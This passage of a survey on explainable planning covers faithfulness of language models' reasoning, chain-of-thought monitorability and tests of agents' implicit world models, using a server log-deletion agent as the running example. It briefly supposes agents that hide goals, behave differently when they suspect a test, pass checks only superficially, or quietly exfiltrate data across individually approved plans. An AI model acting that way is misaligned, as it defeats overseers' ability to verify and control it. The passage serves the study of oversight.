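A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. In a warehouse example by Krarup and colleagues, two robots deliver two pallets in 20 time units. When the user asks why one robot does not set up a certain shelf, the planner makes the robot set it up and then continues as before, which takes 23 units. A stricter constraint requires the action to contribute to a goal through a chain of effects and preconditions. The resulting plan takes 29 units, and in it the robot puts a pallet on the shelf only to pick it up again.

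In the disk-cleaning task, the user would learn more from the stricter version than from the cost. Copying the logs contributes nothing to {space_free}, so no plan satisfies the constraint. This result shows that the real problem is the stated goal, which does not mention the archive.

The comparison also depends on the planner. With an optimal planner, adding a constraint can never lower the cost, so the difference is exactly the extra cost that the user's alternative requires. With a planner that accepts any valid plan, the difference may overstate that extra cost. The alternative may also turn out to have a lower cost, in which case the user was right to object.

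To learn what people ask, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 were contrastive questions that the procedure can handle. The most common type, which accounted for 75 questions, was why the plan contained a certain action at all. The participants knew the planning model well, and people who do not may ask more often how the system works. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), an earlier account of the method, notes that contrastive explanations may not suit every question.

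If the user asks "Why delete the logs at all?", the constraint forbids delete_logs, and the planner finds no plan. Krarup and colleagues do not explain such failures, so the user learns that the alternative is impossible but not why.

### When no plan meets every wish

An explanation of an unsolvable task should tell the user which goals conflict and which they could give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines these sets of goals as conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them would make the rest achievable. A correction is a set of goals to give up so that a plan can achieve all the others, where giving up only part of the set would not be enough.

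Suppose the archive drive is broken and the remote bucket is open to the public. The user has four wishes: free space (*space*), an archived copy of the logs (*archive*), no access for outsiders (*private*) and a total cost of at most 3 (*budget*). A planner can test combinations of these wishes.

| Wishes | Cheapest plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| archive, private | none | conflict |
| space, archive, budget | none (without the budget, the cost is 4) | conflict |
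| space, private, budget | delete_logs (cost 1) | possible |
| archive, budget | copy_to_bucket (cost 3) | possible |
| space, archive | copy_to_bucket, delete_logs (cost 4) | possible |

The two conflicts are {archive, private} and {space, archive, budget}. Every correction must contain at least one wish from each conflict, so a program can compute the corrections from the conflicts. In this example, the corrections are {archive}, {private, space} and {private, budget}.

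Suppose the agent plans delete_logs, which meets every wish except the archive. If the user asks why the logs are not archived, the program selects the conflicts between the archive and the wishes that the plan meets. The answer is that archiving is incompatible with privacy, and also with freeing space within the budget. If the user asks how the logs could be archived, the program uses the corrections that keep the archive. The user would have to give up privacy and either the free space or the budget. The program has no information about which wishes matter most, so the user has to choose.

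The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Explaining why a task cannot be solved also requires proving that no plan exists, which is harder than failing to find one. For tasks with continuous quantities, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists, so Sarwar proves the absence of a plan only within a set bound. Another of Sarwar's methods identifies waypoints that every solution would have to pass and checks whether the system can reach them, which helps show where the task becomes impossible.

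All these explanations depend on the planning model. If the model lacks an add effect, the program may report a conflict that does not exist on the server.

### Asking in ordinary language

Fouilhé and colleagues built a system that lets people ask about conflicts in their own words. Four language-model agents, all running on GPT-4.1-mini, connect the user to the planner:

- The question suggester proposes up to three questions about the current plan.
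- The question translator decides which of six question types the user is asking and which goals the question concerns.
- The goal translator turns a new wish, such as never taking the children shopping, into a logical formula.
- The explanation translator puts the computed conflicts and corrections into ordinary language.

A classical planner finds the plans, and a program built on it computes the conflicts and corrections, so the language models do not decide which goals are compatible. Some questions don't need this computation. The question translator can answer simple ones itself, such as what the user can ask, and it sends follow-up questions directly to the explanation translator.

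The researchers compared this system with an interface in which users chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. They recruited 131 people online to plan a family's afternoon from 19 activities, such as homework, sports and cooking. Each activity was worth 1 to 3 points, and participants had 15 minutes to find a feasible combination worth as many points as possible. The task had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Neither the planner nor the language models had access to the point values.

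| Measure | Language-model interface (66 people) | Template interface (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Correlation between questions asked and score | 0.33 | −0.16 (not significant) |

The scores were practically the same. Users of the language-model interface asked half as many questions, but a single question could cover many goals ("Can I add anything else?"), so the program answered more queries for them in total. They also rated the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier.

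Fouilhé and colleagues also see signs of better performance: scores rose somewhat faster from one attempt to the next, and participants who asked more questions tended to score higher. The difference in how fast scores rose was not statistically significant, and the correlation may only show that motivated participants both asked more and scored more. The study therefore supports the claim that people find the conversation helpful, but not that it leads them to better plans. Both groups received explanations, so the comparison also can't show whether explanations themselves are valuable. Participants in the language-model group asked 62% of their questions by clicking suggestions, so the study tested free questioning less than the design implies.

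### Where the translation can fail

An exact answer does not help if the system has misunderstood the question. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most failures were routing errors, in which the translator either asked for clarification it did not need or treated a new question as a follow-up. In the second case, the user received an answer that no program had computed for that question. To reduce the risk of misunderstandings, the system restates how it understood a question before giving a computed answer.

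The goal translator may be a greater risk, because it writes part of the problem. If it mistranslated a user's wish, the system would correctly explain a conflict the user does not have. The researchers switched the translator off during the study to give everyone the same task, so its accuracy there is unknown.

Errors can also occur when the explanation translator turns the planner's results into an answer for the user. It may have to summarise dozens of conflicts, and the researchers did not measure how accurately it did so. In the disk-cleaning task, it might say that the user can have an archive by giving up privacy, but omit the second goal that the user must also give up. The user would discover the omission only when the planner again found no plan. The translator is instructed to use only the computed conflicts and corrections, but it may not always do so. A program could catch this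 kind of omission by comparing the goals named in the answer with the computed corrections.

The risk is greater when a language model proposes changes to the planning model itself. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes such a system for factories. When a production task is impossible, a solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Language-model agents then explain the conflict and suggest a change to the description of the machines. The system produced concrete suggestions in three of four impossible cases, and it reached a solvable task in all five cases with changed conditions.

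A change to the model can make a task solvable even if it describes the factory incorrectly. Vieira da Silva and colleagues therefore require the user to approve every change, which protects against this error only if the user knows the machines.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons caused its action

A planner's explanation is a claim about the planning model, such as "if you copy the logs first, the minimum cost is 3", and anyone with the model file can recompute it. It does not describe how the planner searched. Krarup and colleagues note that their method cannot explain the planning process, because it works with any planner. This limit hardly matters with an optimal planner, which returns a plan only if no other plan has a lower cost. The fact that justifies the plan is therefore also a condition for the planner to choose it.

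A language agent can give reasons too, either in the reasoning text it writes before acting or when someone asks afterwards. But a language model produces these reasons the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in its design ensures that they match what led to the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision.

One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

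*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes other evidence, from a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. This was visible in the traced computation but not in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and such cases do not show how often this happens.

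Agents usually carry out the decisions they announce. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared each stated decision with the action that followed. The two differed in less than 2% of cases for all three models tested. A cruder method, based on inferring the decision from phrases in the reasoning, had produced mismatch rates of 22% to 26% for two of the models, so some reported unfaithfulness may be measurement error.

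The decisions followed less reliably from the reasons. Wang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to state its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed, the rule for choosing an action, and its decision. In one case, it estimated a 42% chance and needed only 16.7%. Under its own rule, it should have raised the bet, but it only matched the other player's bet, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Departures from a correctly stated rule made up a third of the model's errors that Wang could classify, and 99.5% of these departures were too cautious. Such departures made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

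Random arithmetic errors would have gone in both directions, so the model seems to have had a tendency towards caution that its stated rule did not contain. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced such departures from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The experiment compares what the model wrote with what it did, and even perfect agreement would not prove that the written reasons caused the decisions.

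Models can also answer contrastive questions about themselves, such as what would have to be different for them to decide otherwise. Someone can check the answer by making that change and running the model again, much as a planner tests a constraint. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often named changes that actually altered their decisions. However, one way of prompting made the answers more similar to human reasons but less faithful, so an explanation that sounds right to people may be a worse guide to the model.

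Written reasoning seems to be most reliable when the model needs it to solve the task. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* calls this "faithfulness by necessity" and cites a 2023 finding that reasoning was more faithful in smaller models and on harder tasks. This finding suggests that as models become able to solve a task without writing anything down, their text may reveal less. It is compatible with the newer result that larger models explain themselves better, because the 2023 study examined whether answers were consistent with the reasoning written before them, while the newer one tested whether models could identify what their decisions depended on.

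Recent reports concern monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. Incomplete reasoning text can still reveal a harmful plan, so monitorability does not require full faithfulness. In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might change. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The study relied on two indirect measures, which its researchers call imperfect: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning.

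The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

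### Giving a planner's reasons for a language model's action

If an agent's own reasons for an action are unreliable, a planner could supply reasons instead. The language model chooses the action, someone writes a planning model of the task, and the planner uses that model to explain why the action is good.

Even a correct explanation of this kind shows only that the action can be justified, not why the agent took it. It can mislead the user about what the agent will do when the task changes, as in the earlier example of the agent that wrongly assumed a nightly job had archived the logs.

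A planner is still a better source of justifications than another language model, because a planner can fail to find one. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) points out that a language model asked to explain an action takes that action as given. The task therefore biases the model towards agreement. It can probably produce a reason even for a wasteful plan, whereas an optimal planner would return a lower-cost plan instead. To prevent invented reasons, someone has to set the goal and the costs before looking at the action.

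A justification is enough when the user only has to decide whether to approve a plan. An administrator reviewing mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs needs to know whether the plan will work, what state it will leave the server in and whether a better plan exists. The planner can answer all three questions, and the answers don't depend on why the language model proposed the plan. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models' explanations of their own decisions may be useful for deciding what to do even when their faithfulness is doubtful.

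This requires the planning model to describe the server correctly and include whatever the administrator cares about. The agent must also carry out exactly the approved steps, which a program can enforce by blocking every other call. If the agent may change its plan along the way, its real reasons matter because the administrator has to predict what it will do in situations nobody has reviewed. They also matter to someone investigating an incident, who needs to know whether the agent would cause the same harm elsewhere.

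Someone who carefully checks each plan before approving it can still miss a pattern across plans. Suppose copying to the bucket cost 2, the same as mounting the drive and copying the logs there. An agent whose goal was to move data off the server could choose the bucket every time, and each plan would pass the planner's optimality check. Only someone who compared many jobs would notice that the agent never used the drive.

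## Testing whether the agent's own world model matches the written one

Suppose the maintenance agent wants both free space and an archive, but wrongly believes that deleted logs stay recoverable in a recycle bin. It runs delete_logs and considers the job finished, but the command has permanently deleted the only copy. An administrator who knows what delete_logs does sees that the agent made no attempt to save the logs, and concludes that it did not care about them.

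In the agent's implicit world model, delete_logs makes archived true, an add effect that the written model lacks. The table compares this agent with one that models deletion correctly but is indifferent to the records.

| What the agent believes about delete_logs | What it wants | Its cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are gone for good | {space_free} | delete_logs (cost 1) |
| The logs stay recoverable | {space_free, archived} | delete_logs (cost 1) |

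### Why actions alone cannot separate a belief from a goal

Both agents behave the same way, so watching them repeat the job a hundred times would not tell them apart. With goal recognition, we can infer an agent's goal only by assuming that its beliefs match the written model, in which deleting first makes archiving impossible.

An observer could allow for mistakes instead. Suppose that half of all agents want the archive, that one in ten holds the false belief whatever it wants, and that every agent follows the plan that is optimal given its beliefs. All the agents that only want space will delete immediately, and so will a tenth of those that want the archive. The probability that this agent wanted the archive is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. If half of all agents held the false belief, it would be 33%. The observed action is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely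 from the assumption about how common the false belief is.

A tester can distinguish the two explanations by adding "deleted logs cannot be recovered" to the description of delete_logs. A mistaken agent should then copy the logs first, while an indifferent one should still delete them at once. That added fact is all the mistaken agent needs, but the indifferent one needs a different goal.

Even this test is inconclusive, because an agent may take the new sentence as a hint that somebody wants to keep the logs. A control run could add a sentence in the same tone that doesn't mention recovery, such as "deletions appear in the audit record". An agent that hides its goals might also copy the logs because it suspects a test.

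### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A tester learns more by setting the agent's goals than by only watching it. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and goal recognition infers a goal from a model and actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that one can also derive a model of the environment from the policy and the goals, if the agent is capable enough.

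Their method uses either-or tasks. Suppose copy_logs sometimes fails, and a tester wants to find the success probability p that the agent's choices imply. The procedure has four steps:

1. Offer the agent two ways to succeed. It can take action A first and then have at most k of ten copying attempts succeed, or take action B first and have more than k succeed.
2. Observe the first action, which shows which outcome the agent is aiming for.
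3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 9.
4. Find the k at which the agent switches from B to A, and divide it by ten.

If p is 0.8, the chance of at most 7 successes is 32% and the chance of at most 8 is 62%. A competent agent therefore chooses B for k = 7 and A for k = 8, which gives the correct estimate of 0.8.

The theorem applies to agents that can handle goals with up to n subgoals. For each such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error of the estimate is then at most

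√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.085 with 50 subgoals and 0.027 with 500. It is less informative for rare events. For p = 0.01 and 50 subgoals, it is 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the condition while knowing almost nothing about a fault that affects one copy in a hundred. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for one-step goals gives no information about the transition probabilities.

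In an experiment on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although every trained agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's condition.

The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change, that the agent sees everything and does not act at random, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part, but it still requires that every state be reachable from every other. The disk-cleaning task does not meet this requirement because nothing on the server restores deleted logs. The theorem therefore does not cover the irreversible actions that matter most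 for safety.

The method also recovers how the environment works rather than what the agent believes about it, because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. An agent that loses the records whenever it tries to keep them does not meet that assumption. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a single model, acts on it consistently, and comes close to the best result possible in that model. The tester must also be sure that the agent adopts the goals it is given, and the experiments on goal drift by Menon and colleagues cast doubt on this.

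### What past behaviour says about new situations

Even an agent whose behaviour in one environment is fully known can be unpredictable in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that make prediction easier for an observer. The agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, always chooses what it expects to be best, and has a goal the observer knows.

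In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Hospitals then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a good level. Two internal models can make the same predictions about everything that happens in training but different predictions about these patients. The table gives the share of patients who recover.

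| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients and one with the second would choose A, but the AI's behavior in training doesn't show which model it has.

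The maintenance agent's false belief could have arisen in the same way. Suppose it learned its job on servers where deleted logs went to a recycle bin. It might have learned that deletion is always reversible, or that deletion is reversible only when the recycle bin is switched on. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen, and they won't lead to different actions until it works on a server without a recycle bin.

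Observers can sometimes rule out a decision. In the medical example, they could be certain that the AI prefers treatment B under the new condition only if

P(condition holds and B works) + P(condition holds and A fails) > 1,

where the first probability describes training patients who received B and the second those who received A. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither probability can exceed the share of training cases in which the condition already held, so the observer needs a condition that held in more than half of them. Watching the agent in several environments allows firmer predictions.

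If the agent learns that something unspecified has changed, an observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. The same is true if the agent pursues a proxy for the intended goal and the observer doesn't know how the two are related. If the proxy and the goal usually agree, the observer can still rule out some decisions. In goal recognition, the agent's goal is usually unknown.

Bellot and colleagues' result is compatible with the recovery theorem because it concerns what happens when the environment changes, whereas Richens and colleagues let the tester set many long tasks in one environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to handle new environments than new goals, because transition probabilities do not determine which of two simultaneous facts causes the other.

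### Comparing different routes to the same state

In a planning model, what an agent can do next depends only on the current state. The sequences mount_archive, copy_to_bucket and copy_to_bucket, mount_archive both end in {mounted, archived}, so the same actions must be possible after either. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this requirement into two tests of a trained network:

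- For compression, take two sequences that end in the same state and check whether the network accepts the same continuations after both.
- For distinction, take two sequences that end in different states and check whether the network recognises the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Almost every next turn the networks predicted was legal. But they scored only 0.05 to 0.50 out of 1 on compression, which measures whether a network recognizes that two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, can continue in the same ways. A street map reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations.

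The network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time, but this fell to 6% when the researchers replaced a tenth of its turns with the legal turn it considered least likely. A network trained on random walks was much more robust, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when random detours replaced half of its turns, even though its compression score was only 0.50. A low score therefore indicates that failures are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

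Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect Four to show why checking single steps is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of anything.

The researchers also tested language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information, but its compression score was 0.21. When two descriptions left the same seating plans open, it often accepted different further statements after each.

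Testers can also ask a language model directly to describe the current state of its environment. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the opening moves of 10,000 real chess games and had it write down the resulting board. They checked what share of four-move continuations were legal on both the stated board and the true one. The share fell from about 60% after 5 moves to 1.5% after 50, while the chance of a legal next move stayed close to one. This test needs no access to the network's internals. For the maintenance agent, a tester could ask after every step whether the drive is attached and whether a copy of the logs exists, and compare the answers with the server. A wrong answer can come from careless writing as well as from a wrong world model, so a correct answer is stronger evidence.

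*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test for networks that the tester can retrain. The tester fits the network to many small artificial datasets and checks whether it extrapolates from them as the supposed world model would.

### Searching for legal sequences that cause illegal actions

Ordinary test cases may miss the situations in which an agent's model is wrong. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, deliberately search for such situations. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished, so one illegal choice after such a sequence disproves soundness.

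The experiment used 24 small networks, each with 86 million parameters, trained on chess games. An opponent plays white against the network and makes only legal moves. In the strongest version of the search, the opponent checks each of its legal moves and plays the one after which the network assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. Play continues until the network makes an illegal move or the game ends. Each network played 1,000 games from different openings.

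None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but the search defeated most of them in nearly every game. The best next-move predictor, which had learned from 16 million human games, made an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games. That rate rose to 86% when the games began with 30 random legal moves by each player, which made the positions less familiar. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good games steers towards positions like those it was trained on, which hides the gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

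A similar search on the maintenance agent would vary the server instead of the chess board. The tester could detach the drive after a restart or fill the archive during a copy, keep the changes that make an invalid action more likely, and combine them. The chess method uses the network's probabilities for its next move, and companies do not always provide such probabilities for their models. Without them, a tester can still try many situations and see where the agent fails, but needs more runs.

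A failed search also proves little. In the chess study, the weaker opponents defeated the best network in only a small share of games, so a tester who used only those opponents would have greatly overestimated the network's reliability.

### Reading the agent's state from its activations

Probes examine the inside of the network, so researchers don't have to infer its beliefs from its actions. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write plans for Blocksworld and for a delivery task. They trained it separately on three kinds of data: plans from a classical planner, random walks through the task, and random walks that never return to an earlier state. With each kind, the model solved almost all new tasks of the same size.

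They then cut off its plans at a random step and added each possible next action in turn, valid or not. Simple probes learned to predict from the activations whether the added action was valid and which fluents would be true. The researchers also checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher output probability than every invalid one.

| Training data | Probe for valid actions | All valid actions ranked first by output probability |
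|---|---|---|
| Random walks | almost perfect | 81% |
| Random walks without repeated states | almost perfect | 29% |
| Plans from a planner | almost perfect | 9% |

A model trained on a planner's plans learns which action is useful, and it gives other valid actions as little probability as impossible ones. Its outputs therefore suggest that it hasn't learned the actions' preconditions, even though its activations separate valid from invalid actions. A test that uses only outputs can underestimate what an agent has learned.

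The probes were less successful with fluents. They predicted perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on top of which. On tasks with 6 to 10 blocks, which was more than in training, the model trained on ordinary random walks never reached the goal, while the one trained on a planner's plans reached it in 59% of tasks with 6 blocks and 6% with 10. The probes for valid actions still worked well on these larger tasks.

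Emami and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information that the probes found. Results from the chess networks give reason to doubt that it does. Probes recovered the board well from those networks, but choosing moves to confuse the probe was not an effective way to make the networks play illegal moves. In the networks with the most training data, at least 80% of the illegal moves that this attack produced were also illegal on the board the probe recovered, which suggests that the networks were not using that board to choose moves. The grid-world probes of Arghal and colleagues also do not show whether the model uses the information they found.

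False beliefs are also hard to identify because researchers usually train a probe to predict what is true. If its output doesn't match the world, either the agent or the probe may be wrong. For the maintenance agent, a tester could train a probe for `archived` on cases where the agent clearly knows whether a copy exists, such as after a successful `copy_logs`. If the probe then outputs "archived" right after `delete_logs`, that suggests the agent is mistaken. The evidence would be stronger if changing the activation also made the agent copy the logs before deleting them.

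### Comparing a model's predictions with the rule it states

The simplest repair would be to have the agent write down its own model. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested whether language models can state the rule behind their predictions. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each with a low, medium or high value, and a hidden rule based on at most four of them decided the item's label. Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to determine the rule uniquely. Each model then labelled new items and, separately, stated the rule. The researchers applied the stated rule to the same items and compared the results with the model's labels.

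The models' own predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time, but the rules they stated were right only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying the stated rules overturned 32% to 39% of the correct predictions. When stating rules, the models listed about seven attributes as relevant, almost all of those available, and never named exactly the right set.

The models may have used a correct rule that they failed to state, or they may have predicted labels by comparing new items with the examples, without using any rule. In either case, an auditor who relied on the stated rule would have been wrong about what the model would do.

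Asking the models to reason step by step or revise their answers did not reliably help, but training did. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter model learned to state 97% of rules correctly, and its prediction accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. Training it only to state rules reduced its prediction accuracy to chance. Even the combined training does not show that the model uses the rule it states to make its predictions, and the same doubt applies to an agent's stated reasons.

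Current frontier models also have trouble writing world models, even for environments that someone else has defined. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested language models including Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol on games with a known reference world model. Of 134 generated world models that ran correctly, 28 matched the reference exactly. Most errors were additions, as in the experiment with hidden rules. Results varied between runs with identical prompts, and only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game produced an exact match in all three runs.

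If the maintenance agent wrote a PDDL file of its beliefs, the administrator should treat the file as a set of predictions to test. A file that gives `delete_logs` the effect `archived` would be a useful warning. A file without that effect would be weaker evidence, because the agent might write the correct effects when asked and still act as if deletion were reversible.

### What small models show about frontier agents

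The taxi and chess networks are tiny by current standards, and they were trained only on sequences of moves, without the rules. A frontier agent has been trained on a lot of text about servers, can reason before it acts, and can run a command to see what is on the disk. The small networks' failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a frontier agent will be wrong.

The logic of the tests does carry over. A long record of valid actions is weak evidence of a correct world model, because many wrong models produce valid actions in familiar situations. The fine-tuned Gemma models also show that the choice of training data can change what the outputs reveal without much change in what the activations contain. A company that trains its agents mainly on successful runs might see a similar effect, though nobody has shown this for frontier agents.

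The direct evidence on larger models is mixed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (June 2026), a survey of language models that predict how text-based environments change, reports that models fine-tuned for prediction do much better than models that are only prompted. Computer-use agents identify the result of a single step fairly reliably but do much worse on whole procedures. In one test involving physical environments, frontier models scored near chance at predicting the results of several steps, while people were highly accurate. Models newer than the survey may do better.

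Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on obfuscated tasks shows that a frontier LLM can plan from an unfamiliar planning model in its prompt, but not whether it uses correct beliefs when the prompt doesn't supply them. For an agent on a real server, the practical response is to put the important facts in the prompt and still test whether the agent acts on them.

### When a written model of the environment is enough

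An administrator can sometimes catch a bad plan without knowing what the agent believes. Suppose the agent submits delete_logs as its complete plan for the goal {space_free, archived}. A validator with a correct model of the server finds that archived is false at the end and rejects the plan. It does so whether the agent is mistaken, indifferent or deceptive, because it computes only what the plan would do on the server.

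Rejecting the plan prevents the harm but doesn't show whether the agent was mistaken or indifferent. If the validator reports that no copy exists, a mistaken agent will add a copying step because it wants the archive, and an indifferent one may add it just to pass the check. Both revised plans are safe to run, so the administrator needs to find out which kind of agent it is only before trusting it with work that no one will check.

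As with a planner's justification, this works only if the written model is correct and complete and the agent follows the plan. When the agent chooses each step only after seeing the result of the previous one, a program can compare the state the written model predicts with the actual state and stop the agent when they differ. Irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

If the agent's own model is false, using it in these tools can give false assurance. In goal alignment, the user's suggested plan ends in {mounted, archived, space_free}. According to the agent's false model, the plan mount_archive, delete_logs reaches this state at a cost of 2. The algorithm therefore doesn't query the user, and the agent deletes the only copy of the logs. A correct model of the server prevents this.

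| Tool | Assumption that fails | Symptom | Available repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal recognition | The agent plans with the observer's model | A mistake looks like a different goal | Add false beliefs to the hypotheses, then correct the suspected belief and observe again |
| Goal alignment | The agent correctly predicts what its plan will achieve | The agent asks nothing and misses part of the user's goal | Compute outcomes in a tested model of the environment |
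| Model reconciliation | The written stand-in contains the agent's beliefs | The explanation is true of the server but predicts the agent's next action wrongly | Present it as a justification of the plan, and test predictions about the agent separately |
| Contrastive explanation | The agent compares alternatives as the planner does | The agent keeps its choice after the stated cost advantage disappears | Change the costs and run the agent again |
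| Plan checking | The agent carries out the plan that was checked (its beliefs do not matter) | The agent departs from an approved plan when it misreads a result | Block unapproved calls and compare the predicted state with the real one |
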